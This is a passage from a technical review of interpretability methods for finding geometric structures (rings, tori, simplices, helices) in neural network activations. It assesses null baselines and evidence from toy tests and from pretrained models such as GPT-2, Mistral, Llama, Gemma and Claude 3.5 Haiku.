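A grid this fine makes independent coordinates look dependent when there are few points. By a standard approximation, the error is up to 0.11 bits for 10,000 points, and with 1,000 points the grid has more cells than points. To estimate the error for a particular cloud, one can shuffle b relative to a and recompute I.

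Neither index tests whether a curve is closed. The coordinates of an arch depend strongly on each other, as do those of a ring. The mixture index does distinguish them, though not for the intended reason. With ε = 0.1, the index is 22% for a ring but nearly half for an arch, because each arm of the arch is almost straight and fits inside the band.

When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 atoms by (1 − M)S, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With the two indices combined differently, years came 12th and months 105th. Years, which have no cycle, outranked months both times. A high rank is therefore evidence that a cloud doesn't split into simpler parts, but showing that it is a ring requires a separate test.

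### Random clusters and untrained networks

The other clusters in that ranking are an imperfect baseline because the same algorithm built them from atoms with similar directions, and some may contain real structure. Random groups of atoms with the same sizes and firing rates as the clusters would be a better baseline.

Even random groups of SAE atoms can look organised. Their strengths are non-negative, so three atoms that never fire together produce three spokes whose tips form a triangle. A method that fits simplices to this cloud would correctly report three corners, but the corners need not correspond to three hidden states. Running the method on random groups shows how often this happens by chance.

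An untrained copy of the network shows which shapes are present before learning. Consider a transformer that reads a process with three tokens, such as Mess3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of one vector per token, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If those vectors do not depend on position, the output always lies in a triangle with one corner for each token, even in an untrained network. Since training did not create the triangle, evidence of learned beliefs has to come from how the points are arranged inside it. Shai and colleagues addressed this concern by showing that the fit to the predicted fractal improved during training.

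The untrained baseline is simpler for modular addition. Its embeddings are random and have no cyclic order, so any ordered ring a method finds among them is an artifact of the method.

### A torus and its impostor

Topological methods also produce false positives. A torus has Betti numbers 1, 2, 1 because it is one connected piece, has one loop around the ring and another around the tube, and encloses one void. A hollow sphere with two circles attached at a point has the same numbers, because it is also one piece, each circle is a loop, and the sphere encloses a void. Persistent homology counts these features but does not record how they fit together.

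Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, use cup length to distinguish a torus from a sphere with two circles. Every point on a torus has two angles, θ and φ. In cohomology, a branch of topology, each angle gives a rule that measures how much the angle changes along a short step. The cup product combines two such rules into one that measures the area a small patch covers in both angles. Over the whole torus, this area adds up to (2π)². On the sphere with two circles, θ changes only along one circle and φ only along the other, so the product is zero everywhere. Cup length is the largest number of rules that can be multiplied with a nonzero product, which is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with circles.

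Ivshina and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a torus and 2,000 from a sphere with two circles, then ran the calculation on 150 representative points from each. Persistent homology gave the same counts for both, but only the torus had a range of r over which the cup length was 2. They also added noise to a torus with a tube radius of 2, and the method detected it in every trial with noise of up to 0.2 per coordinate. At 0.3, it succeeded in none of five trials with 150 representative points and four of five with 250. The noise trials measure how often the method misses a torus, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

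Cup length also helps when the most persistent void is misleading. When Ivshina and colleagues attached a sphere to a torus, the most persistent void belonged to the sphere, but the cup-length calculation still identified the torus from its two loops and the second void.

A cup length of 2 does not by itself prove that a shape is a torus, because a Klein bottle has the same Betti numbers and the same cup length in the arithmetic modulo 2 that the software uses. Ivshina and colleagues therefore also require that each loop's rule vanish when multiplied by itself. Cup length would also not have ruled out the torus that appeared among the 59 embeddings with three frequencies in the section on modular arithmetic, because the links between those points do form a torus. Nor can it recover a feature that persistent homology misses, such as the small hole in the logits described in that section.

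### Shuffled labels

Some methods use labels to look for a shape that the researcher specifies. Supervised multidimensional scaling, which Tiblias and colleagues introduced, begins with a guess about the distances between labels. For dates on a circle, with each date y expressed as a fraction of the year, the guess is

d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The method uses multidimensional scaling to place the labels at these distances, then fits a linear map W from the activations to the resulting positions. On held-out data, it measures the mismatch, or stress:

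S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. They test seven candidate shapes and compare the scores.

A flexible map might fit any shape to any labels, so they repeated the analysis with shuffled labels. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, the scores were:

| Task | Best shape | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
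| Date | Circle | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Season | Clusters | 5.51 | 1.00 |
| Warm or cold month | Clusters | 6.05 | 0.38 |
| Length of time | Logarithmic line | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| Historical event | Semicircle | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| Frequency of a habit | Logarithmic line | 3.41 | 0.52 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 5.67 | 0.96 |

All the scores fell, most of them sharply. The time-of-day score fell less, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the drop was even smaller, from 1.04 to 0.98. When compared with a circle, a shapeless, normally distributed cloud in two dimensions has a stress of 1 − 2/π at its best scale, which gives a score of 1.01. The supposed circle in Qwen therefore scored hardly better than the cloud. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle for this task at the token that states the time, but not at the end of the prompt.

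A large drop shows that the activations contain the label, but not that the proposed shape is correct. The warm-or-cold task has one of the largest drops, yet it has only two labels, and two clusters fit almost any shape equally well. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that six of the seven shapes had identical scores on this task in a separate analysis that resampled the data 500 times.

The dates again raise the question of whether the shape is a semicircle or a full circle. In the resampled analysis of the same Llama model, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15 and the straight line 1.85. All three are far above the shuffled score, so this control does not show which shape is right. Tiblias and colleagues relied on statistical tests across the resampled datasets, which consistently ranked the circle first. Resampling shows that a ranking is stable but adds no new data. Planting circles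 and semicircles with the same amount of noise would show how often the method picks the right one.

Tiblias and colleagues used another baseline to test whether the model relies on the shapes. Adding noise to the subspace their method found reduced the model's accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. But a few random directions out of thousands will mostly miss whatever the model uses. Random directions with as much variation as the found subspace would be a fairer comparison.

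### Tuning a blind method against the answer

Labels can influence the reported result even when the method never uses them, if the researcher reports only the setting that best recovers the planted shape. This concern applies to Levinson's 39 SAEs in the belief-state test. If 39 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.11 above the average.

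The number of groups, the block size and the dictionary size can all leak the answer in the same way. To avoid this, a researcher can tune them on one planted dataset and score on another, or choose them with a rule that uses no labels, such as agreement between training runs. If the method gets 39 attempts on the planted data, it should also get 39 on the null data, and the researcher should compare the best result from each.

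### What a sound toy test includes

- **Realistic null data.** The data keep the smoothness, firing rates and correlations of the planted data but lack the shape.
- **A near miss for each shape.** A test for rings includes open chains and separate points on a circle. A test for tori includes a sphere with two circles.
- **Random baselines.** The researcher repeats the analysis on an untrained copy of the network and, for dictionary methods, on random groups of atoms.
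- **Shuffled labels.** These apply to any step that fits a map to labels, including the final scoring.
- **Settings fixed in advance.** The researcher chooses them without the planted answer and reports every setting tried.
- **A false-alarm rate.** This takes many null runs. If a method reports no shape in 100 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

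## The same methods applied to pretrained models

Pretrained models have no planted geometry, so researchers need something else to check a method's results against. They have used the meanings of words in the prompt, the model's predictions, interventions that change its output, and circuits that others had already worked out.

### Calendar rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

In 2024, Engels and colleagues took an existing SAE with about 25,000 atoms for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They clustered the atoms by the angles between them, as they had done for two planted rings, but asked for 1,000 groups instead of two. They then decoded each group on its own and ran PCA on the result. They inspected the plots for about 500 groups by eye and found three that looked like rings: days, months and the years of the 20th century. The years probably form an open arc, though, as the previous section explained.

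The rings were usually clearest in the second and third components. The first component mostly reflected activation strength, which set the radius of the ring, so the whole shape resembled a cone. Anyone who plotted only the first two components could easily have missed the ring.

For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 atoms on more than a billion tokens. Spectral clustering was impractical at this size, so they linked each atom to the two atoms with the highest cosine similarity to it, removed links below 0.5, and treated each connected component as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8, of which they inspected about 2,000. They again found shapes for days and months, but no other shape that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. Across the two models, about 2,500 sets of plots yielded five calendar shapes.

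The clusters also depended on the cosine threshold. If it was too low, all the atoms merged into one cluster, and if it was too high, every atom stood alone. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between, but Engels and colleagues identified that range by checking for the weekday cluster, which someone looking for an unknown shape could not do. Inspection by eye also favours familiar concepts, because a reader recognises the order of the months at once but might see only scattered words in a ring that represented something less familiar.

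Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the rings. They asked 49 questions of the form "two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly, about as many as random guessing would get, so the task could not show whether GPT-2 uses its ring.

In Mistral, the intervention moved the activation to another day's position on the ring and set everything outside the ring's plane to its average. The score was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative score means the intervention worked.

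| Where the plane came from | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered SAE atoms from layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Probe fitted with weekday labels at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.03 |

The plane from the clustering worked nearly as well as the labelled one at layer 8, and much better at layer 6. This is good evidence that the blind search had found something Mistral uses. The researchers still relied partly on labels, since they chose the weekday cluster by looking at it and used the names of the days to locate each day within the plane. The test also used only the seven positions of the days, so its result is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' later finding that the ring consists of seven separate states.

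On the same task, Engels and colleagues saw no ring for the answer in the leading principal components of Mistral's later layers, because stronger signals from the question hid it. They then used regression, which required labels, to remove everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the number of days alone. The first two principal components of what remained at layer 25 showed a clear ring, arranged by answer.

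### Scattered atoms in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues used labelled sentences in place of planted manifolds. The nine sets covered colours, temperatures, ages, places, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. Some came from templates, such as sentences that state a person's age, and others from existing datasets. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

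They trained SAEs of five types: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active atoms across a batch) and Matryoshka. For the main analysis they kept the 16 of their 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then repeated the test from their synthetic benchmark, adding the most useful atoms for each manifold one at a time. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the number of dimensions the manifold needs, then levelled off. They concluded that the SAEs spread the manifolds over many atoms instead of capturing them compactly.

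The published curve averages over manifolds and SAE types, which could obscure individual cases of capture. The target is also less certain than in the benchmark, where the researchers knew each manifold's exact contribution. Llama's activations contain whatever else varies between the sentences, such as how the tokenizer splits a number, and the SAE may need extra atoms to represent it. But Bhalla and colleagues show that a few principal components describe the same activations well, so unrelated variation is unlikely to explain the whole result.

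The atoms for years show how complicated the tiling can be. In most of the SAEs, some atoms followed the last digit and fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. The last-digit atoms respond to many separate points in the sequence of years instead of one stretch, and may represent the written digit more than the date.

The shape of each atom's region also depends on the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the weekday ring and coloured each point by its strongest atom. TopK SAEs divided the space into angular sectors, whereas SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it along straight boundaries. A boundary between two atoms' regions is therefore weak evidence of a boundary in Llama's representation.

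Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the best overall match between two sets of objects. The atoms' directions matched poorly between SAEs. Their activity on random text matched slightly better, and their activity on a single manifold matched closely. The researchers take this to mean that the SAEs preserve the same geometry but divide it differently. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, though, because if the inputs differ mainly in temperature, any SAE that reconstructs them accurately must have atoms whose activity varies with temperature.

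They also tested whether Llama uses the manifolds. For the temperature manifold, they averaged the activations within successive temperature ranges, joined the averages into a path, and moved one sentence's activation along it. The probabilities of words such as "cold" and "hot" changed smoothly. A smooth change does not by itself show that the curve matters, because small steps in almost any direction change a network's output gradually. A path of equal length that leaves the curve would have been a useful comparison.

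### Regrouping Llama's atoms

The next question was which measure of similarity best identifies atoms that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five:

- the cosine between the atoms' directions
- the probability that one atom fires given that the other does
- the correlation between their strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with how often they would by chance
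- the couplings of the Ising model

They took the three best atoms for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and displayed the similarities between all nine. The Ising couplings and the conditional probabilities separated the three groups most clearly. Cosines and correlations did not separate them.

The comparison is small, with nine atoms and only 9 same-group pairs out of 36. The selection procedure may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage, because it removes what one atom explains before choosing the next and so tends to pick atoms that point in different directions. Clustering by direction does work for some manifolds, since it found weekdays in both GPT-2 and Mistral. The comparison also gives no clear reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional probability. Days and months often occur together, so they would be harder to separate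 than days and colours.

Projecting Llama's activations onto the space spanned by the directions of the best three atoms for days or colours showed the continuous shape most clearly. Plots based on the atoms' strengths were less faithful. The dictionary can therefore contain useful directions even when the encoder assigns strengths that distort the shape. The repaired mixture of factor analysers showed the same pattern on planted data.

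Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full blind search on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 atoms. The search returned groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had labelled sentences for. It also returned a shape they had not looked for, which seems to represent how imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many groups the search returned in total, how many had no visible structure, or what it returns for random groups of atoms, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The measurement shape is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with labelled sentences and an intervention. They describe this kind of regrouping as "possible but unreliable", because atoms that respond to several things make the pattern of joint firing less clear.

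### Thirteen candidate simplices in Gemma

Levinson took the method that had recovered five planted processes and applied it to Gemma-2-9B. The SAE for layer 20 came from Gemma Scope and had 16,384 atoms, about 68 of which fire on a typical token. Levinson sorted the atoms into 512 groups and, in a separate run, into 768, then fitted simplices with two to seven corners to each group's contribution. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 atoms each looked like good candidates, 11 with three corners and two with four.

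As a null control, Levinson randomly divided the atoms into groups with the same distribution of sizes and applied the same screening. Three random groups passed, compared with 13 real ones. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, at least 13 of the 16 passing groups would be real about 1% of the time. But the real groups had an advantage because the clustering had already selected atoms that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. The result shows that the clustering finds compact geometry, but that geometry need not represent beliefs.

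Levinson's main test addresses this gap. As the previous section explained, atoms can form a triangle without representing mixtures of beliefs. In that case, Levinson reasons, one atom should predict the next token as well as the whole triangle does. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Compute each activation's barycentric coordinates, meaning its weights on the corners.
2. Choose the 50 next tokens whose log-probabilities vary most.
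3. For each token, fit a linear regression from the coordinates to its log-probability, and measure R² by cross-validation.
4. Do the same with each atom's strength alone, and keep the best atom for that token.
5. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the coordinates have the higher R² across the 50 tokens.

Levinson ran the test separately on points near the corners and on points in the interior. Five of the 13 real groups passed at least one version:

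| Group | Number of atoms | Tokens won near the corners | Tokens won in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| Three random groups | 17, 47 and 51 | 0 to 22% | 0% |

The caption of Levinson's table mentions a random group that passes in the interior, but the main text says none does. The table's figures support the main text, since no random group won on any token there.

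Five passes against none is not decisive, because all three random groups would fail 29% of the time even if passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real. Two of the random groups also faced a harder test because they were much larger than any real candidate, and the best of 51 atoms is harder to beat than the best of six. The very small p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, don't resolve this. With 50 tokens, the smallest possible p-value is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, and it means only that the coordinates won every time. The 50 results are also probably far from independent, because they come from the same activations.

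A triangle that contains no mixtures can also score well on the test. Suppose three atoms never fire together, each responds to one of three equally common kinds of text, and a token's log-probability is 0, 1 and 2 units above a baseline in the three kinds. The coordinates identify the kind of text, so they predict the log-probability perfectly, with an R² of 1. The best single atom distinguishes only one kind from the other two and has an R² of 0.75. The coordinates predict better because they supply two free numbers and an atom supplies one. It would be fairer to compare them with the best pair of atoms.

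Group 768_596 resembles this example. At each of its three corners, one atom accounts for 97 to 100% of the group's activity. In the interior, where mixtures should matter most, its coordinates had a mean R² of −0.003, against 0.093 for the best atom. Group 512_181 is a better candidate because its coordinates had a higher R² than the best atom on every token in both versions. Near the corners, the means were 0.612 and 0.539. But Levinson could not give the group's corners consistent meanings and suggests that its 26 atoms may combine several unrelated distinctions.

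The steering test also failed to separate real groups from random ones. A language model described the texts near each corner. Levinson then pushed Gemma's activations towards a corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched the description. Eight real groups had clear enough descriptions to qualify. The best real group, 768_596, scored 0.419, but one random group scored 0.358, slightly above the second-best real group at 0.356. Each score is the highest from three kinds of intervention at three strengths, so selection has raised them all.

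Levinson emphasises that 768_596 is the only group that both passed the prediction test and steered well. The descriptions suggest that its corners stand for the third, first and second person. The judge could rarely recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text (accuracy 0.069), so the evidence comes mainly from the other two. The automatic labels for the atoms that dominate those two corners concern programming and charitable donations, which does not fit a distinction between third and first person. Levinson calls the results preliminary and says confirming them would require text in which the hidden state is known.

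### Curves and lighting in image models

Images allow closer control, because an experimenter can draw a curve at any angle and show it to the network. Researchers first found neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at certain orientations, and later work with SAEs found atoms that filled most of the gaps between those orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer on the same classifier and found one block that stayed active at every orientation. As on synthetic vectors, the method captured in a single block a manifold that an SAE had split among several atoms.

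This is the block described in the section on synthetic vectors. Its single, double and triple loops hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. A curve and its 180-degree rotation have the same position on the double loop. This could explain an older observation that some curve neurons respond to both, since their activations may depend on position on the double loop.

Loops of this kind can describe any closed path, so Fel and colleagues compared the block with a null baseline and called the result "far from random". The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline. Random numbers with no smoothness would spread the variance over many loops, but a network's response to a slowly turning curve is bound to be fairly smooth. A random walk that returns to its starting point would on average put 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance into the first three loops, or 83% in total. The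 89% figure is therefore only modest evidence for a special code based on these loops. The block's response to every orientation is better evidence that it has captured the manifold.

Fel and colleagues then studied DINOv3, an image model from Meta, where they had no list of manifolds to check against. They compared featurizers by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

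L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term is the information needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active. The others are the information needed to specify the coordinates z, the remaining error r, and the dictionary D, which is shared over N tokens. To choose the accuracy, the researchers degraded DINOv3's activations and measured the effect on other tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly declined until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation required about 0.9.

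At the 0.8 level, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and they beat single directions at every dictionary size. Much of the difference comes from the formula's first term, since naming 8 blocks out of 8,192 takes 89 bits, while naming 32 atoms out of 32,768 takes 362. But the formula treats each atom's firing as unpredictable. If certain atoms of an SAE usually fire together, a better code could use that pattern to shorten the SAE's description. The comparison supports block sparsity as a compact description, but it does not show that the blocks are the model's own factors.

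The researchers also measured how many of its directions each block uses. They calculated the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The average settled at about three, even when they gave each block 16 directions, and they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions. However, the stable rank can be much smaller than the number of dimensions a manifold needs. In the InceptionV1 block, the three main loops occupy six dimensions, but the stable rank is only about 3.4, because the single loop spreads its 59% of the variance over two directions and the strongest direction therefore holds about 30%.

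In another experiment, they controlled the hidden variable directly by rendering 12 three-dimensional models while moving the sun around and above them. The norm of one DINOv3 block tracked the true brightness of the scene. This comes close to a planted test in a pretrained model, because they knew the lighting in every image. However, it tests only the block's norm, and a single direction might track brightness just as well.

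### Known circuits in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn compared neighbour distance minimisation with circuits that other researchers had traced in GPT-2. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, and its variables are the information passed between them, such as which name appeared earlier in a sentence. If a subspace holds one of these variables, replacing its contents with those from another input should change the model's answer predictably, while doing the same to other subspaces should have little effect.

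They found a strong connection between the subspaces and the circuit variables. They also applied the method to models with about two billion parameters and reported separate subspaces for information from the prompt and knowledge stored in the model's weights. These tests use an external standard that does not depend on anyone recognising a shape in a plot. But they cover only the few variables researchers already understand, which are mostly discrete. The results are therefore evidence that the method can separate kinds of information, but not that it can recover a curved manifold.

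### Planted scores and evidence from real models

The planted results in this table measure different things on different data, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Result on planted data | Evidence from pretrained models | Substitute for ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering SAE atoms by direction (Engels and colleagues) | Almost exact recovery of two rings | Day and month rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B; the weekday plane changes Mistral's answers | Calendar words and interventions |
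| Individual SAEs, without regrouping (Bhalla and colleagues) | Best compact capture near four active atoms, but incomplete | No compact capture on average in Llama-3.1-8B | Labelled sentences |
| Regrouping atoms by Ising couplings (Bhalla and colleagues) | All eight shapes visible in plots | Three known concepts and one new candidate in Llama-3.1-8B; no false-alarm rate | Labelled sentences |
| Clustering atoms and fitting simplices (Levinson) | Mean R² of 0.61 for five processes | 5 of 13 real groups and 0 of 3 random groups pass the prediction test in Gemma-2-9B; steering does not separate them | Next-token probabilities and judgements by language models |
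| Block-sparse featurizers (*Structuring Sparsity*) | Mean R² of 0.93 to 0.97 | One block covers all curve orientations in InceptionV1; shorter descriptions than SAEs in DINOv3 | Drawn curves, rendered scenes and description length |
| Neighbour distance minimisation (Huang and Hahn) | Correct subspaces in small tests, some mixing in larger ones | Subspaces correspond to circuit variables in GPT-2 | Circuits traced in earlier work |

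## How far toy results carry over to frontier models

Toy results could carry over to large models in two senses. The shapes seen in toy networks could also occur in large models, or methods that are reliable on toys could also be reliable on large models. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but it gives little support to the second, because researchers mostly used labels to find the shapes in large models.

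### Waves and helices in models that add

Ordinary addition, which language models learn from text, is a natural comparison for the modular addition that toy networks learn. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of two numbers, each up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 and took a Fourier transform of the scores. Among the high-frequency waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one of period 10 depends only on the last digit.

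To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow ones or the fast ones, with the border at a period of about 10. The model's accuracy was then:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The size of the errors depended on which waves were missing. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

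The peaks alone do not show that the numbers lie on rings. Ten unrelated vectors, one for each last digit, would also give peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, because any quantity that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with those periods. But the peak at 3.33 would then be about as strong as the others, and Zhou and colleagues do not list it among the strong ones.

A toy version of this task would have led to the wrong prediction about the pretrained model. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on the same sums, it reached 94.4% accuracy, but the fast waves did not appear. It approximated the answer and was often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% when trained from scratch. When they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. The waves therefore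 came from pretraining on text. Their periods follow the decimal system, whereas the frequencies in models trained on modular addition vary from one training run to the next.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a shape to the activations themselves. They studied GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for the number a as a linear function of

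a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a generalised helix, because it combines a line with circles. To test it, they gave the model a prompt with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted one for a. They then measured how far the logit of the correct sum for a rose. In GPT-J, these were the largest gains at any layer:

| What they inserted | Gain in the logit |
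|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result is not due to a flexible formula.

The slowest circle is weaker evidence of a cycle than the others. A wave of period 100 completes only one cycle over the range from 0 to 99, and a line combined with one such wave also describes the arch that PCA produces for an open chain. The helix also doesn't capture everything that the models store about numbers. The principal components did better than the helix when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that there may be further structure.

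Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into the answer. They identify this method as the Clock, an algorithm first proposed for toy networks. But they could not isolate the multiplication that the Clock requires, so they do not know how the MLPs build the new helix. The waves in a + b are not enough to identify how the MLPs build it, because toy networks whose first layer forms a disc or a torus also end up with such waves. The helix for a + b also explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama was the most accurate of the three models, getting 98% of sums correct against 81% and 77%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama uses a different type of MLP.

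### A counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024 by their employer, Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted most breaks correctly.

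Gurnee and colleagues found that the character count lies along a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe could read the count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance. Interventions provide stronger evidence than this percentage, which is unremarkable for a smooth curve, since a long random walk would put about 91% of its variance into its first six components.

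In one test, the researchers removed the subspace of the curve from a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. The comparison with a random subspace of the same size is weak evidence, as it was for Tiblias and colleagues, but it is more convincing that the damage was mostly limited to line breaks. In the other test, the researchers took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

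The model also uses the curve to detect when the end of a line is near. It compares the character count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This rotation raises the cosine between matching points from at most about 0.25 to close to 1, so the heads respond strongly near the end of the line. This would not work if the count were stored along a single direction, because a linear map can only stretch or shift it.

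Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with a dictionary of 10 million atoms to describe the curve. Ten atoms responded to the character count, each over its own range, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Two or three fired at a time, and the ten together reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks. This is tiling in Bhalla and colleagues' terms, because capture would require at most six atoms, all firing along the whole curve.

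Michaud and colleagues warned, based on toy experiments, that a larger dictionary might use its extra atoms to tile common manifolds ever more finely. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found atoms with very similar ranges in each, so the larger dictionaries did not tile this curve more finely. They did find another kind of splitting, in which three atoms covered the same range of counts but responded differently to the width of the line. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one manifold in one model.

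### Why text statistics produce curves

These examples could be lucky cases. A reason to expect similar shapes more widely comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Saxe and colleagues had shown that a linear network forms a ring if its items have ring-like similarities. Karkada and colleagues show that ordinary text has such similarities. How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the number of months between them. In their notation, the probability that words i and j occur near each other is

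Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, and the function C is the same everywhere in the year. They call this property translation symmetry.

Word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such counts, are simple enough for an exact calculation. Their principal components are approximately the eigenvectors of a table with the entries log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). For a cycle, these are sines and cosines, as they were for the six items of Saxe and colleagues, so the months form a ring, with ripples from the faster waves. If the association decays exponentially with distance, the variance of the waves that complete n cycles per year is proportional to

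1/(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance over which the association decays, measured in half-years. With σ = 1 and many evenly spaced words, the simple ring holds 59% of the variance, the double loop 16% and the triple loop 7%. For words on an open line, such as the years of a century, the theory gives a rippled curve whose ends do not meet.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from a large language model, and found close agreement. They then deleted every sentence that contained the names of two months. The months still formed a ring in embeddings of moderate dimension, because many other words also vary with the time of year. January and February occur near similar words even if they never appear together.

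This calculation is the best reason to expect such shapes in frontier models, which also learn from text. It does not depend on a toy task or on the size of the model. But it is exact only for word embeddings, and a deep network may transform the shapes in later layers. It also gives no reason to think that a model uses the shapes. If months form a ring in embeddings that only summarise word counts, we should expect a ring in a large model by default, and it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it.

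The theory does not directly cover quantities that the model computes itself, such as the number of characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples in their curve with a different argument that leads to the same mathematics. Suppose that the representation of each count should resemble those of neighbouring counts and be unrelated to those of counts further away. This is easy with 150 dimensions. With only six, the best approximation keeps the six strongest waves, which makes the curve ripple. They saw the same effect in a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere attracted their neighbours and repelled the rest.

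Both explanations suggest that the usual benchmarks plant the wrong kind of ring, because theirs are flat. Given the percentages above, a block-sparse featurizer with two directions per block would miss 41% of a ring's variance, and one with four would still miss 25%.

### What differs between toys and large models

Whether a method carries over depends on more than the shapes. The planted tests in this field differ from large language models in at least these respects:

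| | Planted tests | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factors | 5 to 128 manifolds, or 16,384 directions | Unknown |
| Factors active at once | Four or five manifolds, or about 34 directions | Unknown |
| Correlation between factors | Usually none, or weak and random | Follows from what texts are about |
| Atoms that respond to several things | Present in some tests | Common |
| Labels | Available for every factor | Available only for concepts that someone thought of |
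| Size of the network | No network, or a small one | 7 to 9 billion parameters in most of the language models tested, about a trillion in the largest open-weight models |

**Number of factors.** The factors in a small test can overlap as much as those in a large model, even if there are far fewer of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to have as much overlap as their benchmark has with 16,384, so their benchmark is probably not too easy in this respect. But it tests only directions, and the largest benchmark with manifolds has 128 factors.

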